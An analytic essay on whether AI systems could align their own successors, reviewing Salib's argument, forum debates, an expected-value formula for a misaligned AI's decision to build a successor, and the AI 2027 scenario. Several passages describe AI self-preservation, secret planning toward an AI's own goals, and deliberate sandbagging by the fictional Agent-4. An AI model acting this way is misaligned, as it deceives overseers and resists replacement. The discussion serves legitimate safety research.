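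In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Their mistake did no great harm in the meantime. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

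Some of these problems should shrink when the reviewer is an AI as capable as the researcher. It could follow the difficult arguments, read all the papers, and recognise mistakes that look alien to people. To that extent, the argument supports the gap view. But a similar AI would be more likely to share the researcher's errors, and it would have to rely on the same substitutes for a real test. Bowkis and colleagues also expect supervision to become harder over time, because more capable agents produce more complex research and because the number of ways to be misaligned grows. The second reason supports the power view if aligners don't improve enough to keep up.

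Undetected errors also mean that nobody can calculate the failure rate from the chain's record. Twenty approvals in a row might mean that all twenty steps succeeded, or that the third one failed and a flawed agent has helped write every assessment since. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure part of the loss. One team has an agent hide errors in a body of research, and another team, with an AI's help, tries to find them. Repeating this with each new generation in both roles would show how the share of missed errors changes, at least for errors planted deliberately.

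## Whether an AI could easily align its own successor

The AIs in these chains try to pass on human goals. An AI could instead want a successor that shares its own goals, whether or not humans would approve of them. If alignment is hard for reasons unrelated to the aligner's capability, this AI has the same problem its makers had, and it may decide not to improve itself.

### Why a capable AI might decline to improve itself

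The forum post *If alignment is hard, then so is self-improvement* considers an AI whose goals aren't the ones its makers intended. Becoming more capable would help it pursue those goals, but the improved version might have different ones. The post argues that an AI about as intelligent as a person would realise this, and wouldn't improve itself unless it could guarantee that its goals would survive. A misaligned AI therefore couldn't rapidly make itself superintelligent without first solving alignment.

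*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* raises much the same question. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) The usual arguments that alignment is hard don't depend on how intelligent humans are, so an AI should be as worried by them as we are. If they depend on something else about humans, such as how different our brains are from an AI, the people who make them ought to say so.

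Both the gap view and the power view give an AI reason to be cautious about building a successor. Suppose humans at a capability of 100 build an AI at 120 and fail to give it the goals they wanted. The AI then considers building a successor at 140. On the gap view, aligning the successor is as hard for the AI as aligning the AI was for humans, and the AI's own goals are evidence of how badly that can go. On the power view, it is even harder because the successor would be more powerful than the AI. Building a successor at 125 would reduce the difficulty on both views, but on the power view some difficulty would remain because of the successor's absolute power.

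It doesn't follow that the AI would refuse to improve itself, because it might accept the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve a share v of what it wants if it stays as it is, a share V with a successor that has its goals, and nothing with a successor that doesn't. If q is the chance that its goals survive, building the successor is worthwhile when

q > v / V

An AI that expects to achieve 10% of what it wants alone, and 90% with an aligned successor, should build one if the chance that the successor is aligned (q) is above 11%. If the AI could already achieve 60% alone, q would need to be above 67%. So a weak AI may have good reason to gamble even if alignment is very hard, because it has less to lose than a stronger one. If humans are about to replace the AI anyway, the share it can expect to achieve alone (v) is close to zero, and building a successor is worthwhile even at a very low q.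 A successor that kept only some of the AI's goals could also be better than none.

One commenter on *If alignment is hard, then so is self-improvement* points out that an agent unwilling to accept any risk would never do anything. Another calls the problem a "speed bump". Understanding the danger is not enough to stop intelligent beings from building ever more capable AIs, since humans are doing so without having solved alignment.

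### Salib's three abilities

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, first considers whether an AI could simply copy its goals into its successor.

Suppose AI1 learned to make paper clips through a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour during training, and copies this function into AI2. If the function rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, AI1 has created a more capable competitor for the same metal. AI1 could avoid this by having both AIs work for a shared score, but AI2 might still learn different goals from that score. AI1 may value bending metal because that earned it rewards, while AI2 may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The factory owner would be very happy with AI2, but AI2 would be using the metal for something AI1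 doesn't care about.

This kind of mistake happens in real systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI by rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. To pass on the goals it had actually learned, such an AI would have to find them among billions of numbers in its own network. Humans can't do this either, so Salib concludes that AIs would find aligning their successors roughly as hard as humans find aligning AIs.

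Whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align the improved version.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, stops when it recognises the risk, and continues after solving alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without pausing | High |
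| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because easier abilities usually come first. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable AI might have conflicting ones. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. Humans fit this pattern too. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, a few can build better AIs, and nobody has solved alignment.

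He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human capability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. Humans would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs do.

Salib finds some comfort even in the scenarios where AIs learn to align other AIs before they learn to improve themselves. Those scenarios are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too. But this doesn't follow if an AI has advantages in aligning its successor that humans lack. Alignment could then be easy for the AI but still hard for humans, which would be the most dangerous combination.

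He also treats alignment as something an AI either can or can't do. If the power view is right, an AI might be able to align its next successor but not the one after that. There could then be several pauses, some far above human level.

### What an AI would have that its makers lack

An AI might have advantages in aligning its successor that depend on neither the capability gap nor its own level of capability. One possible advantage is access to its own weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a network behaves. But human developers already have access to the weights of the AIs they build, and anyone can download those of an open model. Understanding the weights is the hard part, and today's models can't read their own goals from their weights any more than people can read theirs from their neurons.

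An AI's weights contain the goals it wants to pass on, whereas humans have no file containing theirs. A commenter on *If alignment is hard, then so is self-improvement* argues that an AI could therefore leave its goals alone and improve other parts of itself. Another commenter asks how the AI would know which parts to leave alone if it didn't know where its goals were.

Some upgrades, such as faster chips, more memory, or a calculator, largely avoid this difficulty. Today's models already get them without retraining. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe way for an AI to improve, but he thinks large gains might require it to build something like a chip factory, which humans could notice. He also warns that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities.

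Like an AI aligning its successor, human developers can copy an AI and test it thousands of times. But the AI could also have copies of itself judge the successor by its own standards, whereas human raters often disagree with one another and with the company that hired them. This is technically possible today, since developers already use models to grade other models. However, the copies share the same blind spots, and they can still have different goals if those goals refer to the copy holding them. For example, if AI1's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, a copy of AI1 is a competitor.

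More testing can't reveal flaws the aligner doesn't know how to detect. *Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario* illustrates this with an aligner that can detect half of all possible flaws. It rejects 99 models and keeps the hundredth, which passes every test. If the undetectable flaws are just as common and independent of the others, this model has only about a 1% chance of being free of them too. An aligner that could detect 90% of the possible flaws would have about a 40% chance of choosing a flawless model, though it would have to test about 4,000 models to find one that passed.

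An AI and its successor might think in similar ways, which would make the successor easier for the AI to understand. The main reply to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* relies partly on this idea. According to the reply, humans struggle with alignment because AIs think in ways so alien to them, while a slightly superhuman AI could study itself, experiment on copies of itself and build something similar but better.

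Today's models may have some of this advantage. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes, which suggests that these models share some concepts, though two systems can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The advantage would shrink if the successor had a very different design.

**Keeping the old model inside the new one.** *Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario* also suggests building the old model into its successor. The new model would consider many plans, and the old one would check them against its own goals. The old model would probably be much smaller, so the checks could take fairly little compute. If one check took a fiftieth as much compute as running the new model once, 50 checks would only double the total.

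Developers already do something similar when they use smaller models to score and monitor larger ones. But the old model would still be judging a more capable one. The new model might learn to propose plans that only looked good to the old one, much as over-optimised models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned to produce answers that only looked good to learned judges.

### Whether alignment theory is a one-time cost

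An AI could also benefit from alignment research done by earlier AIs. The forum writer who expected superintelligences to need only minutes for alignment accepted that the first AI to attempt it might have to work out most of the theory. But it would have to do this only once, and later upgrades would then take almost no effort. A thousand years later, AIs that were taking stars apart could check a successor thoroughly with a joule of energy. Since a hostile successor would be a disaster, they could easily use ten times as much energy and check everything twice.

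If the theory costs F and each upgrade then costs c, the total cost of n upgrades is

F + n × c

If the one-time work F is 1,000 units and each upgrade adds c = 1 unit, a hundred upgrades take 1,100 units, or 11 each. The average falls towards 1 as the number of upgrades grows.

The other writer replied that the problem changes as minds become more powerful. Better tools for understanding networks will appear, but so will new kinds of networks, and there may never be an easy method that works on all of them. For example, a neural network with the goal of making paperclips might design a faster version of itself for specialized hardware. It may not know how its weights produce that goal, so it couldn't easily make sure that the new version shared it.

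If every new design needed another 200 units of research, a hundred upgrades would take 21,100 units, or 211 each. The first writer conceded that different designs might need different mathematics, but doubted that anyone would have to redo alignment theory from scratch each time.

If alignment took only a one-time effort, it would get easier as AIs became more capable. The reply gives a reason to doubt this, but it doesn't establish the power view. If each design took a steady 200 units of effort, each upgrade would be as hard as the last, as the gap view predicts for steps of equal size. For the power view to hold, the effort would have to keep rising.

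Evidence from today's models can't settle whether an AI could easily align its successor, because nobody yet has the theory that would make later upgrades easy to align. Developers do reuse some methods from one model to the next, such as training on human ratings. But AISI found that newer models are becoming harder to oversee, so developers have to redo some of the work. Someone who thinks alignment takes a one-time effort could reply that developers haven't finished it yet.

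### Agent-4 and Agent-5

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes an AI's failed attempt to align its successor. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to help train Agent-4 to follow the company's rules. The attempt fails for much the same reasons that the human staff fail. Agent-3 can't judge well enough whether the training has worked, and the decision-makers won't sacrifice enough capability for safety. Although Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, further training makes its internal language as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans.

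Agent-4 develops its own goals and secretly plans to build an Agent-5 that will serve them. At first, it knows little more than humans do about how an AI's goals work, and it has no special insight into its own mind. But its 300,000 copies, each working at 60 times human speed, can do 1.5 million years of human work in a month.

A shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much all this labour can achieve. Agent-4 therefore concentrates on understanding how networks work, which takes a lot of thought but relatively little computing power. It starts with tiny networks, finds methods that also work on larger ones, and finally applies those methods to itself. It can then rewrite much of its own network as readable code, and the result is Agent-5.

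Agent-4 also makes the task easier by choosing a simpler goal. Its own desires conflict, and it can't decide which of them are its real goals, so it builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. Humans could try something similar by building an AI to follow their instructions, so the advantage isn't unique to AIs. The simpler goal still leaves Agent-5 to work out what being safe for Agent-4 means.

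In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4, but Agent-4 soon succeeds in aligning the much more capable Agent-5. This could happen if alignment gets easier as AIs become more capable. But a fictional scenario isn't evidence that it would happen, and this one requires Agent-4 to solve a problem that humans hadn't solved, and to do so in about a month.

Gatlen, who wrote a response to the scenario, doubts that a month would be enough. Gatlen puts the chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 sufficiently in that time at 7.4%, and the chance that Agent-4 would believe it had done so at 21.3%. These figures are guesses, but they imply that if Agent-4 went ahead because it believed it had succeeded, there would be at least a 65% chance that it was wrong.

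If Agent-4 weren't confident, Gatlen thinks it might deliberately slow down the work. It could write worse code than it could otherwise, or draw attention to problems with Agent-5 that would take time to fix. Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that this would cause a delay of at least three months. Since Agent-4 has a 78.7% chance of not being confident, the overall chance of such a delay is about 46%.

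In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 already holds back research that would lead to its replacement. The disagreement is about whether it would also hesitate to build a replacement it had designed itself. It couldn't hesitate for long, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind OpenBrain. Gatlen accepts that competition might eventually force Agent-4 to build Agent-5 even if it hadn't solved alignment. Waiting would then leave Agent-4 so little chance of getting what it wanted that even a poorly aligned successor could be worth the risk.

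### How much today's models help

Current models do a good deal of the work of building their successors, but it is hard to measure how much this speeds up research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because so few people took part and because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

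Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher there could achieve. This estimate is much lower than eightfold because researchers do more than write code. Kwa assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

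There is no sign yet of the plateau Salib predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of models that reason before they answer. But Salib's prediction was about AIs that could choose whether to improve themselves, and humans still make that choice. Developers also choose the goals they want the next model to have, so a model can do much of the work of building its successor without having to pass on its own goals.
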